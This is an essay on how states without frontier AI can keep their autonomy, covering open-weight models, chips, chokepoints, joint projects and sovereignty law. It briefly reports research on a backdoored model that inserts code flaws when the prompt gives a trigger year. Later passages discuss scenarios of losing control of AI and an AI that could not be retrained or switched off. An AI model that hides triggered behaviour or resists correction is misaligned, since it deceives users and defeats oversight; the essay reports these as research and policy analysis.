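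The best open models are Chinese, but that may matter little in an emergency, because China cannot take back a model that someone has already downloaded. Leicht, quoted by Axios after the suspension, said that Chinese models could be an attractive back-up for some uses because open weights carry "relatively little risk". Some risk remains, since nobody can fully inspect a model for hidden behaviour. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A defence ministry would therefore have good reason to refuse a Chinese model. It could use an American open model instead, but Raschka calculated that the best of these, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

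The larger risk is that developers stop releasing new open models. Leicht asks whether China would keep giving its models away once other countries relied on them. A country could keep using the last model it downloaded, but its three-month lag would eventually grow to years.

American companies can also influence the gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Some open-weight developers improve their models by *distillation*, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Leicht reports that distillation is part of how Chinese companies have stayed close to the frontier, and that it requires almost unrestricted access to the stronger model. If American companies limited that access, open models might fall further behind for users in every country, and the supplier state would gain leverage even over countries it had never threatened. Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress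 comes from distillation, so how far the gap would grow is uncertain.

### Could people take the work back?

A country that lost both the best models and the chips to run others would have to rely on people. That can work well if they still know how to do the job. In June 2017 malicious software disabled the computers of the Danish shipping company Maersk. According to its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, the company reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and meanwhile its staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand. Maersk still had workers who knew the job because its computers had helped them without replacing them.

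People may lose skills quickly even when they keep their jobs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics had the AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so other changes could explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, a hospital that lost its AI would do worse than before it adopted the AI.

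Some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still control the plane and read its instruments fairly well without automation. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed. If office work is similar, an accountant might still remember how to enter a payment but be slower to notice that it looks wrong.

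Losing former workers to retirement and other jobs is a bigger problem than their skills fading. Suppose a tenth of an occupation's former workers become unavailable each year and nobody trains to join it. Then 59% of them would be left after five years and 35% after ten. If AI had been doing 30% of the country's work and all the remaining workers came back after five years with their skills intact, the country would still lack people for 12% of its work (0.3 × 0.41). Training replacements at a steady pace over three years would mean losing about 18% of a year's output, 24 times as much as if the country had been able to switch to an open model.

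Even that may be optimistic, because cheap AI can increase the amount of work. If a company does twice as much bookkeeping once AI makes it cheap, its old staff could do only half of it without AI. The company could give up the less useful half, but it might have built products that need all of it. New staff would also need experienced people to train them, and employers are already hiring fewer young workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI.

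Britain's submarine industry shows how hard it is to rebuild a skilled workforce. In the 1990s the country went for years without designing a new nuclear submarine, and the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness shed most of its workers. When the yard began to build the Astute class in 2001, it lacked experienced designers and managers. The first boat was years late, and the first three together went more than £1 billion over budget. Britain got the programme back on course partly by bringing in engineers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. If the United States cut off a state's access to American AI, that state might not be able to count on American help to rebuild its workforce.

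## What can states without frontier AI do to keep their autonomy?

Japan, Canada and most European countries are rich but have no company that makes frontier AI. They are *middle powers*, states other than the United States and China that have economic or diplomatic weight. They can rent foreign AI, run open-weight models, bargain for better access or try to build a frontier model together. The cheaper options leave them heavily dependent on other states, while a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion and might fail.

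### Four possible futures

The best choice depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, focus on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of open or cheap ones (the frontier premium). Each variable can be high or low, which gives four scenarios: "Chokepoint World", "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage".

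In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. Huge amounts of computing power make the leading models much better, their developers stop rivals from training on the models' answers, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict access. A middle power's best protection may be a *chokepoint*, a step in the supply chain that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace.

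If frontier AI is only slightly better than other AI, a state has less to fear from losing access to it and more to gain from using AI well. The state has time to adapt if progress is slow, but adopting late does more harm if progress is fast. If frontier AI is much better but progress is slow, access is the main problem, although governments have longer to negotiate it.

At the end of 2026, AI is progressing fast, but using frontier models seems to bring only a modest advantage in most office work, because the best open-weight models are only about three months behind. The advantage is larger in cybersecurity. This could change quickly. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that the speed of progress and the size of this advantage are linked, since both could increase if models improve mainly through more computing power. They therefore look for strategies that help in several scenarios,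 and judge that a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them.

### Adopting foreign AI widely

Leicht and Ball argue in *The Race Worth Winning* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) that middle powers cannot win the race to build AI but could lead in using it. A state would buy frontier AI from abroad and focus on adapting its ministries and companies to use it well.

Making it easier for workers to change jobs costs far less than building AI models, and most of the difficulty is political. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that governments should do this even though voters will want the opposite. If the law keeps people in jobs that AI does better, their employers may lose customers to more automated companies. In his hypothetical example, a country holds unemployment at 5% for a year or two and then sees it jump to 15%. He would compensate workers who lose out, but admits that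 a guaranteed wage suits a 55-year-old factory worker better than a 23-year-old programmer who wants a career.

Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that a country that shut out foreign AI to protect itself could still grow, but its exports would buy a shrinking share of what the rest of the world produces. South Korea and Taiwan protected their industries for a time and then competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country without frontier AI would probably be growing more slowly, so opening up again would become harder every year.

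Adopting AI raises a country's output but doesn't make it less dependent on its suppliers. Forethought suggests that adoption gives a country some protection, because AI companies lose more by cutting off a heavy user, but the user also loses more. In the earlier example, the share of output that the user state lost in a cut-off was about 45 times the share that the supplier state lost. If the user state doubled its use of AI, both losses would double and the ratio would stay the same.

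States can limit some of the risk of relying on foreign AI through good contracts and technical preparation. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, recommends a remedy for each kind of pressure. A state should own the software that connects AI models to its records and procedures, so that it can change supplier if prices rise. It should buy from data centres in several countries to protect itself against shortages. To prepare for a complete cut-off, it needs its own secure data centres for defence and other vital work, and a fallback model from a company in a closely allied country, such as Mistral in France. Leicht does not think any affordable arrangement can entirely remove the risk of a cut-off.

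### Running open-weight models on domestic chips

A government that runs an open-weight model on chips inside its borders does not need the developer's permission to keep using it. ORF Middle East, a research institute, judges that Chinese open-weight models are already good enough for most business work and cost a fraction of what American ones do. The Tony Blair Institute argues that a country can gain a lot from AI without building the largest models.

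The main cost is chips. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that 3 million advanced chips would cost $275–300 billion to buy and install in reasonably secure data centres, or nearly $100,000 each. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports that in July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven large computing centres, called "gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. The total, about $35 billion, is 5% of what five American technology companies expected to invest in 2026 alone. At Leicht's estimated price, it would pay for roughly 350,000 to 380,000 chips. That many chips could still run many public services, provided that governments have first claim on the chips in an emergency.

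This strategy replaces dependence on a model with dependence on chips, which is milder because installed chips keep working after a dispute with the country that supplies them. But chips wear out and demand grows, so the state has to keep buying more. Japan's Noetra project, backed by 44 companies and organisations, is developing models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia, so the US government could stop it from expanding. Brookings recommends that middle powers buy reserve stocks of chips together and design their systems so that work can move from one supplier to another.

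The strategy also fails if open models stop keeping up with closed ones. The Austrian institute oiip writes in *The Great AI Game* that open models have repeatedly closed the gap within months, but it expects this to protect other countries only "for now". Leicht suspects that Chinese companies are giving up on open releases. The evidence is mixed, since the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, as recently as November.

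Leicht also doubts that a middle power should pay for a "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States restricts the best models, he argues, a follower can no longer see the models it is meant to copy, and second place may be worth little. If access stays open, a country can import something better. This leaves out the possibility that access is open one month and closed the next, as happened in May and June 2026. A model three months behind would be a poor substitute in a cyberwar but a very good one for administering pension payments. Leicht accepts that a follower is useful as a back-up, and his objection is much stronger against a government that expects its follower to reach the frontier.

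### Trading data centres or investment for access

AI companies need more computing capacity than they can easily build in the United States. Leicht therefore proposes that a middle power help them build data centres on its soil in exchange for a written promise that its companies will get new models on the same terms as American companies. He thinks an offer of one gigawatt within one to two years would interest a leading developer. By his estimate of chip prices, a gigawatt costs about $50 billion, but the AI or cloud company could pay most of that. The host would mainly contribute land, electricity and quick permits.

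The promise would give the company a reason to lobby Washington on the host's behalf, since an export ban would force it to break a contract and it might lose the computing. Leicht prefers deals with companies because deals with the US government tend to spread to other subjects. Britain signed a technology agreement with the United States in 2025, but talks stalled that December after American negotiators added food safety standards to the discussion. OpenAI later backed away from its planned British data centre, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

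A state that hosts data centres may get little in return, as the example of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows. In May 2025 the UAE agreed with the United States to build a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia joined the first stage, and the UAE promised to help finance data centres in the United States that were at least as large. In return it gained access to American chips. Leicht says the UAE lacked the bargaining power to ask for guaranteed access to AI models as well, because many people in Washington opposed selling it the chips at all.

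Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies: aligning with a superpower, specialising, sharing sovereignty with other states, and hedging. A state can align with a superpower and still train its own models, as the UAE does with open-weight models such as Falcon. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) concludes from the UAE and India that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, but that they do not have to depend on the United States or China.

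A promise of equal access protects a country from commercial discrimination much better than from an American security order. Leicht points out that equal treatment would not have helped in June 2026, since Americans lost access to the models too. A private contract also could not override a later order that cut off only foreigners.

A foreign-owned data centre may be worth more to the host state than the promises that come with it. In an emergency, the host government could take over the chips and run an open-weight model on them. This would probably end foreign investment in its data centres for many years, so it is a last resort, but a state that rents computing abroad does not have that option.

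Forethought also suggests that middle powers invest in AI companies in return for guarantees. Owning shares would give these countries' citizens part of the profits, which matters if AI moves income from workers to owners. Shares would do less to secure access to AI, because shareholders cannot make a company violate export controls.

### Holding a chokepoint

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If a government could credibly threaten to withhold such products, the United States would have a reason to keep supplying it with AI.

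These positions took decades to build, so a country cannot simply buy one. It can, however, lose one if the companies behind it are sold to foreign investors. Leicht warns that these investors may offer a seemingly excellent price for factories that will be worth far more once AI can run them, and he wants governments to screen such sales.

Chokepoints in the AI supply chain are harder to use than to own. Cutting off access to rented AI takes effect the same day, but a ban on new lithography machines would leave existing ones running, and a lack of spare parts and maintenance would shut those down only gradually. Most of the best machines from the Dutch company ASML go to Taiwan and South Korea, where other companies make America's chips, so a Dutch ban would hurt two other middle powers first. ASML also depends on the United States, where it builds the light sources for its machines. Withholding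 memory chips would work faster because every new AI chip needs them, but the American company Micron makes some too.

Brookings advises middle powers not to use these positions to apply pressure, because Washington could respond by limiting chip sales, imposing tariffs or threatening security cooperation. It suggests that they instead treat mutual dependence as a reason for both sides to show restraint, and concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Under this approach, which Brookings calls "modular sovereignty", countries share the expensive parts, such as computing and large training runs, but keep control over how they use the results.

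The United States could resist even this cautious version. The European Union, Japan and South Korea have all joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft letter in which the State Department would tell signatories not to join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target is a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Nobody has confirmed that the State Department sent the letter.

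Britain has skilled researchers but no obvious chokepoint. Companies worldwide use chip designs from Cambridge-based Arm, but Arm is listed in New York and majority-owned by Japan's SoftBank. *Locked in* (November 2026), a study by the British think tank IPPR, concludes that Britain is unlikely to control a chokepoint alone even after ambitious reforms. It reports that the United States has asked AI companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a close alliance does not guarantee access even for safety testing. IPPR recommends that Britain manage its dependence together with other middle powers, which could become indispensable as a group. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly recommends that Britain's Sovereign AI Fund support open-source developers in Europe and the Commonwealth.

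### Building a frontier model together

The Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes the choice for states that cannot build frontier AI as one between dependency and weakness. They can adopt American or Chinese systems and risk data theft or restricted service, or do without. A joint project would be a way out. Leicht estimates what it would cost over four years:

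| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3 million chips, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to limit political opposition, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Temporary computing until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
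| Total | $486–511 billion |

These figures are rough guesses. For example, Leicht allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but the $5–8 million a year he suggests paying each of them would come to less than $5 billion over four years. The project's total cost is large but affordable, at about 2% of one year's combined output of the European Union, Canada and Australia, or half a percent a year over the four years. He thinks those three are the most likely founders, because Britain, Japan and South Korea would not want to risk their relations with Washington.

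A successful project would end the members' dependence on foreign models, though not on Nvidia's chips. Leicht proposes protecting the chip supply with a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would withhold lithography machines and other supplies if the United States blocked chip sales. Nvidia, which wants many customers and needs those supplies, would then have a reason to lobby Washington on the coalition's behalf. But without South Korea, the coalition could not withhold memory chips, the supply whose loss would be felt soonest.

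The project would also need American coding agents at first, since AI now does much of the programming at AI companies. Members might defect in return for better access of their own, so Leicht wants them to commit their money irreversibly. Voters might turn against the project as AI began to replace workers. He thinks it could produce a frontier model about two years after launch if everything went well. Starting six months later would add at least $100 billion to the cost, because chips would be scarcer and the leaders further ahead.

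Leicht does not expect any of this to happen. He published the estimate partly to show what real independence would cost, and he considers a half-funded attempt worse than none. In a reply, *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj accepts that a coalition is necessary but would use its chokepoints to bargain for access instead. If that worked, it would save $500 billion, and if the coalition fell apart, its members would have found this out without spending much. Bargaining seems a sensible first step, but it would leave them dependent on an American promise, and long negotiations could make the larger project unaffordable.

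### Buying independence like insurance

The economist Tera Allas (2026) writes in *AI and sovereignty* that governments should ask which parts of AI sovereignty are worth paying for, rather than whether they are sovereign in AI. Countries import many things from only a few suppliers, but she cites a McKinsey finding that alternative supplier countries exist for three-quarters of this trade.

Even without another supplier, a buyer usually has alternatives. It can switch to a similar product, as food companies could use synthetic vanillin if Madagascar stopped selling vanilla. It can also make the same product in a different way or go back to older technology, such as paper street maps. Or it can rebuild the industry at home, though this may take years and cost a great deal.

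Using several suppliers and keeping older technology as a fallback only partly protect a state that depends on AI. Several American companies sell frontier models, but the US government can restrict them all, so a buyer should consider how many countries its suppliers come from as well as how many suppliers it has. Going back to older technology would mean having people do the work again. That is harder than taking an old street map out of a drawer, because an accounts department that closed ten years ago no longer has staff ready to do the work.

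Allas compares independence to an insurance policy against an unlikely but very costly event. Take the state from the earlier example, which has an output of $2 trillion, relies on foreign AI for 30% of its work and pays $60 billion a year for it. Suppose that owning enough chips to take over that work with open-weight models would cost $6 billion a year more than renting, after subtracting what the chips earn in ordinary years. This reserve is worth buying if:

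annual chance of a cut-off × loss prevented > $6 billion

With the reserve, the work is 10% worse for three months after a cut-off, and the state loses $15 billion. Its loss without the reserve depends on what else it can use.

| Alternative without the reserve | Loss without the reserve | Loss prevented | Annual chance of a cut-off that justifies the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another foreign supplier, 10% worse for a year | $60 billion | $45 billion | Above 13% |
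| People, after five years in which nobody trained for the work | $360 billion | $345 billion | Above 1.7% |

For a state that can easily rent from someone else, the reserve is worth buying only if it expects a cut-off at least once every seven or eight years. If the state would have to rebuild its workforce, the reserve is worth buying even if it expects only one cut-off every 57 years. A state can also buy a reserve for only its most important work. If a tenth of the work accounts for half of the damage, a reserve for that tenth costs $0.6 billion a year and is worth buying even if cut-offs are a fifth as likely. This favours starting with hospitals, tax offices and power grids.

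Nobody knows the real probability of a cut-off, and one 19-day suspension is too little evidence to estimate it. The calculation also leaves out some benefits. Allas notes that domestic capability brings skills and bargaining power even if a cut-off never happens. A reserve could also make a cut-off less likely, because a supplier state gains little by threatening a country it can barely hurt.

### If one superpower wins outright

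Insurance helps only if the country can recover. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, Amadori and colleagues consider a future in which it cannot. They assume that AI progress is fast and no international agreement restrains it. Once AI automates most AI research, the state with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead keeps growing. It eventually gains a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome every other state.

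In a model by Amadori and colleagues, the AI race between superpowers can end in three ways: one side wins, people lose control of AI, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war to stop its rival. Middle powers can neither catch up nor make the superpowers stop. They can ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager".

A state that relies on a patron with frontier AI to protect its autonomy needs that patron to win the AI race, keep control of its AI and avoid a devastating war. The patron must then choose to respect the state's sovereignty, because the state would have no way to resist. If the patron had a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance of meeting each of the other three conditions, the strategy would succeed about 26% of the time (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that even a state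 with a trustworthy patron could easily lose its autonomy.

The conclusion depends heavily on the leader's advantage continuing to grow. So far, open models have stayed within months of the frontier, and shortages of electricity, factories and materials could slow a leader even if AI did all the research. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that the future is harder to predict if AI stops improving before it can automate AI research. Even then, they expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if companies in the superpowers automate large parts of their economies.

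Forethought proposes a plan in which middle powers first keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI improves. They adopt AI, host data centres, build factories and help the United States compete with China, which gives Washington a reason to keep them strong. They also make credible preparations to turn to China, and possibly sell it chips and chipmaking equipment, if the United States refuses them frontier AI. At a late stage, they would demand the means to disable American data centres, which they could use if Washington broke its promises.

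If allies begin to lose their leverage anyway, the second stage is to insist that the United States build its most powerful AI so that it refuses to attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. America could still become as rich as it liked. This restriction would give allies the protection that the Vassal's Wager lacks, but they would have to secure it before the race was over.

Forethought itself has serious doubts about the second stage. The promise would bind the United States only if Americans could never retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently giving it considerable political and military power. To verify this, allies would have to judge whether the whole American state could defeat its own AI, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war. Inspecting how the AI was trained would not be enough.

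The first stage is more practical, though the threat to turn to China is weak for countries that rely on American troops. South Korea could hardly sell China its best memory chips and expect the United States to keep protecting it from North Korea. Smaller demands, such as guaranteed AI access for hospitals and power companies, would be more credible.

### Which strategies survive if AI does most of the work?

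Wide adoption of AI would still raise output, but on its own it would become the most dangerous strategy, because it would leave the country with the least human labour to fall back on and nothing to bargain with for access to frontier AI. The economic benefits would also be less certain. Leicht, who favours adoption, told 80,000 Hours that there is "no good answer" to what an economy does if AI does all the jobs. The United States would face the same problem, but it could at least tax the AI companies.

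Domestic chips would become more valuable as the workers AI had replaced became harder to bring back. But a country would need far more chips, and it would have to install them before a crisis. The open models would also have to stay close to the frontier. If they didn't, domestic chips would still keep the country's essential services running, but its exporters would fall behind.

Hosting data centres could stay valuable as long as AI companies are short of land and electricity, which favours Canada, Australia and Norway over crowded countries with expensive power. Chokepoints in factories and materials should last longer than those that rest mainly on expertise, because AI could help rivals acquire it. Even ASML's position could weaken if AI made it much quicker to design a competing machine, although a rival would still have to build and test it.

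Of the five strategies, only a joint frontier model would give middle powers the best AI without another government's permission, but it is also the one they are least likely to carry out. A cheaper option would be to combine domestic chips, an open-weight model ready to run on them, and a shared bargaining position based on the members' chokepoints, land and energy. That could protect a country from a temporary cut-off even after AI had taken over most of its work, but it would offer little protection if a single state gained the kind of lead that Amadori and colleagues describe.

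## Is this leverage a sovereignty issue of its own?

A government that buys spare chips in case the United States cuts off its AI is treating machine labour as a supply risk, as it would oil. Some writers think this dependence also raises a sovereignty issue. After the June 2026 suspension, the columnist Ross Douthat warned in The Straits Times' *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (2026) that if American AI spreads through other countries' economies, the US government "will control the on-off switch". He acknowledged that this might be too alarmist, since open models may stay competitive and Europe may keep bargaining power through other technologies.

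Calling this leverage a sovereignty issue of its own could mean that it is large, that it differs in kind from older forms of dependence, or that it needs its own category in law or policy. These claims need different evidence, because leverage can be large without being new, and a new kind of leverage might still fit existing law.

### Work in every sector, including the government's own

If one country's models did a third of the work in another country's banks, hospitals and ministries, suspending access to them would disrupt all of these institutions at once, and no hospital could borrow staff from another. When imported steel runs short, by contrast, builders and carmakers suffer first, and other firms have time to adjust.

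Relying on rented AI for the government's own work could also leave a state unable to act in an emergency. Singh and Sengupta cite the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined sovereignty as the power to declare the exception, meaning to decide when a crisis justifies suspending the normal rules. A government that ran its emergency services on rented AI could still declare an emergency. But if the emergency began when the supplier cut off the AI, the government might have nobody to carry out its orders.

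A supplier could also influence a ministry without cutting it off. If a benefits office let a foreign model decide claims and the supplier's government ordered a change in what the model will do, an official abroad would have changed how the ministry treats its citizens. That comes close to the outside authority that Krasner's Westphalian sovereignty excludes. In a mild example, Anthropic added a filter to Fable 5 without any foreign government's agreement, in order to end the suspension.

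However, electricity has long powered every sector and ministry. Singh and Sengupta think AI, like power grids and the internet, could outgrow any single state's control and come under standards that alliances of countries agree on. A ministry can also protect itself from unwanted changes by testing each new version of a model, keeping officials who can overrule it, or running a fixed open-weight version. These precautions work only while the ministry employs people who know enough to notice a bad decision.

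### Permission that has to continue

Rented AI, like cloud software, works only as long as the supplier and its government allow it. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

A country's access to money can also depend on another state's permission. Panama uses the US dollar as its everyday currency. In March 1988 the United States, trying to remove Panama's ruler, General Manuel Noriega, helped freeze the country's money in American banks and stopped supplying dollars. Panama's banks closed for about two months, the government struggled to pay its staff, and output fell by more than a tenth that year. Yet Noriega stayed in power until American troops invaded in December 1989.

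So long before AI existed, a foreign government could cut off something that every sector needed, and great damage did not guarantee obedience. But Panamanians kept their skills, and bank clerks could go back to work as soon as money was available again. A country that lost access to AI years after its clerks had retired could not recover that way.

The need for permission also comes from renting AI, not from AI itself. A state with enough chips to run open-weight models doesn't need permission, but most states can get machine labour on a large scale only by renting it.

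### A power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit explains why a power can do harm even if nobody uses it. He writes in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and understands freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, a person is free in a choice only if nobody else has the power to interfere with it at will. People under a kindly despot might live exactly as they please, but they are not free, because the despot could start interfering at any time.

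*The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) extends the idea of domination to states. An outside body dominates a state if it can remove or penalise one of the state's options, or deceive the state about it, and the state cannot control whether it does so. That body could be another government or, in one of Pettit's examples, a multinational company that lets a government know it will relocate unless taxes fall. A government that shapes its laws to please such a body is no longer fully under its citizens' control, so the citizens are less free as well. Pettit thinks dominating a state is wrong only because of the people for whom the state acts, so a dictatorship could not make the same complaint on its own behalf.

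By this definition, the US government already had power over countries that relied on American AI before it sent its letter in June 2026.

Finland's Cold War experience illustrates how such a power can work. When a government that Moscow disliked took office in 1958, the Soviet Union withdrew its ambassador and halted trade talks, and the government fell within months. For decades afterwards, Finnish politicians and publishers often avoided offending Moscow even when it had not complained. Finland was legally sovereign throughout. But Soviet military power backed the trade pressure, so the case cannot show what economic dependence alone would have done.

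Pettit's example of the multinational suggests an answer to the objection that refusing to sell something is not interference. Any company may relocate, but one that makes its decision depend on a country's tax rate attaches a penalty to a choice that belongs to that country. Similarly, a user state has no obvious right to another country's best model, but it has a much better claim to set its own taxes and choose its own allies without risking its access to AI.

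Pettit calls choices that deserve this protection "sovereign liberties". All peoples must be able to make these choices at the same time without harming one another. For example, every state can set its own taxes, but they cannot all have first claim on the same chips. He expects countries to settle the full list through long debate.

Pettit judges whether a people enjoys these liberties by asking whether its representatives can talk straight to other countries, without sounding as if they are begging. Allied leaders talked straight during the June 2026 suspension, but they depended little on Fable 5. A finance minister whose tax office ran on American AI might speak more carefully.

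Pettit's argument is a good reason to take unused leverage seriously, but it applies to more than AI. The European Union has a similar power over small countries that need its market, as does Taiwan over everyone who needs its chips. The argument also applies only where somebody makes a decision. A country that gets fewer tokens is dominated if an American official arranged the shortage, but not if chips are simply scarce, and it may be unable to tell which happened. Some critics find Pettit's definition too narrow, because an arrangement that nobody chose can leave people just as powerless.

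### Having nothing to bargain with

Reed (2026), introducing an interview with Leicht, asks whether a country without frontier AI could still count as sovereign, since without economic leverage it could do little to refuse a dominant power's demands.

Leicht himself wants middle powers to hold something that creates "some minimal mutual dependency". An AI system may design a cancer drug, but somebody still has to test it and build the factory that makes it. A country that does this work can threaten to stop. If machines elsewhere take over the work, the country loses this leverage, even though its laws and borders haven't changed.

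Being a few months behind in AI could make this worse. Leicht suggests that companies with the best AI might register patents first, then use what they learn from each product to improve the next. He doubts the delay matters much while a new product still takes 24 months to come off the production line. It would matter more if factories were automated and could change products quickly.

Small states with hardly any economic weight have sometimes refused the demands of strong ones. Iceland had about 220,000 people in 1976, when it won a dispute with Britain over 200-mile fishing limits. It had warned its allies that it might close a NATO air base they badly needed. Its bargaining power came from its location, which no machine could have replaced.

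Leicht's remarks also weaken the case for treating the problem as one of AI. Reed asked how a coalition could build a frontier model without American retaliation. Leicht replied that the United States could impose tariffs or withhold intelligence, and that no clever AI policy would prevent this. He said countries need "generally more geopolitical leverage". If he is right, AI is a new cause of an old problem, which is that weak states cannot refuse demands. A stronger army or more trading partners might then help such a state more than a national AI model would.

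### The Nicaragua judgment

A state that rents all its AI keeps its seat at the United Nations, its borders and its right to ban the supplier. International law mostly protects rights of this kind, and the leading case on economic pressure offers little protection to a state in this position.

In the 1980s the United States armed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The United States also stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and, in May 1985, banned all trade with the country. Nicaragua argued that the economic measures together amounted to unlawful intervention in its affairs.

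In 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a state intervenes unlawfully when it coerces another over matters the other may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Arming the contras met this test, but the economic measures did not. A state does not have to keep trading with another unless it has promised to.

In a 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce, the United States and Nicaragua had each promised to give a year's notice before ending free trade and navigation between them. Washington gave notice on the same day that it announced the embargo, so the Court found a breach. The treaty allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests, but the judges held that the United States could not decide alone what was necessary. They saw no evidence that Nicaragua's policies, which Washington had criticised for four years, had become a threat in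 May 1985.

Nicaragua therefore got more protection from an ordinary commercial treaty than from the principle of sovereignty. If the judgment still represents the law, the United States could stop its companies from serving a user state without breaking the general rule against intervention. A treaty that required notice would give that state a stronger case, though much would depend on the wording. The world trade rules on services, for example, let a government take certain actions it "considers necessary" for its security, which leaves judges less to review.

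The Court rejected only the complaint in front of it, so more severe economic pressure, such as a cut-off that closed hospitals, might be judged differently. Even a favourable judgment might not help quickly. The embargo on Nicaragua ended only in 1990, after voters there had replaced the government.

### Do international rules cover leverage without a threat?

Three other texts look more promising at first. In December 1962 the UN General Assembly voted 87 to 2, with 12 abstentions, for a declaration on natural resources, according to the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*. The declaration, printed in the General Assembly's *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1803 (XVII)* (1963), recognises peoples' permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth. They can set conditions on foreign investment and nationalise property in the public interest if they pay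 compensation. A later resolution, the General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources*, applies this to resources "whether found on land or in the sea".

This would help a country that mines metals for AI chips or hosts data centres, since it could control what foreigners do with its ore, land and water. But it does little for a country that rents AI, because a foreign model is not part of its natural wealth. The most relevant passage is in the preamble, which rejects giving technical assistance on conditions that conflict with the recipient's interests. That might cover an offer of AI in exchange for a military base, if AI counted as assistance. But preambles do not create duties, and General Assembly declarations do not bind states by themselves.

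The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations*, adopted in 1970, recalls a duty to refrain from "military, political, economic or any other form of coercion" against a state's political independence. A supplier that threatened to cut off a country's AI unless the country left an alliance would seem to violate this duty. The United States had dismissed a similar declaration in 1965 as a statement of political intention, not law. The International Court of Justice noted that the United States made no such statement about the 1970 declaration.

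The third text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument. It lets the EU retaliate when another country applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. President Trump's January 2026 threat to impose tariffs on several European countries unless Denmark gave up Greenland fits this definition. The June 2026 suspension does not, because nobody has reported that Washington asked a European government for anything.

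The instrument is also slow. Normally, the Commission has up to four months to examine a measure and the Council of member governments decides within ten weeks. The Commission can then take up to six months to consider a response, which should usually take effect within another three months. If every step took the full time, the process would last about 15 months, compared with 19 days for the suspension. The EU can act faster, and the prospect of retaliation may deter a threat, but a user state could not count on the instrument to restore its AI in time.

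EU lawmakers take a broader view of the law than the Court did. In the regulation's preamble, they treat the 1970 ban on economic coercion as binding on all states once the pressure is serious enough. In 1986 the Court did not find even a total trade embargo sufficient. The two positions are compatible only if the threshold is very high. Only some of the EU's countermeasures require the coercion to be unlawful, so the EU can use the others even when it is lawful.

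None of these rules covers leverage without a threat. A supplier that quietly gave a country fewer tokens, without saying what it wanted in return, would probably break none of them. Better drafting could help catch disguised threats, but leverage itself would be hard to ban. A country has leverage as soon as it owns something that others cannot do without, so there is no act for the law to forbid.

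### Neo-colonialism and dependency theory

Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of Ghana, described much the same condition in *Neo-Colonialism* (1965). A neo-colonial state has "all the outward trappings of international sovereignty", but outsiders direct its economy and, through it, its policy. Nkrumah wrote that a foreign power could do this by helping to pay the state's running costs, controlling its banks and foreign exchange, or supplying civil servants for posts where they could dictate policy. A foreign AI model that drafts a finance ministry's budget would be a modern version of the last method.

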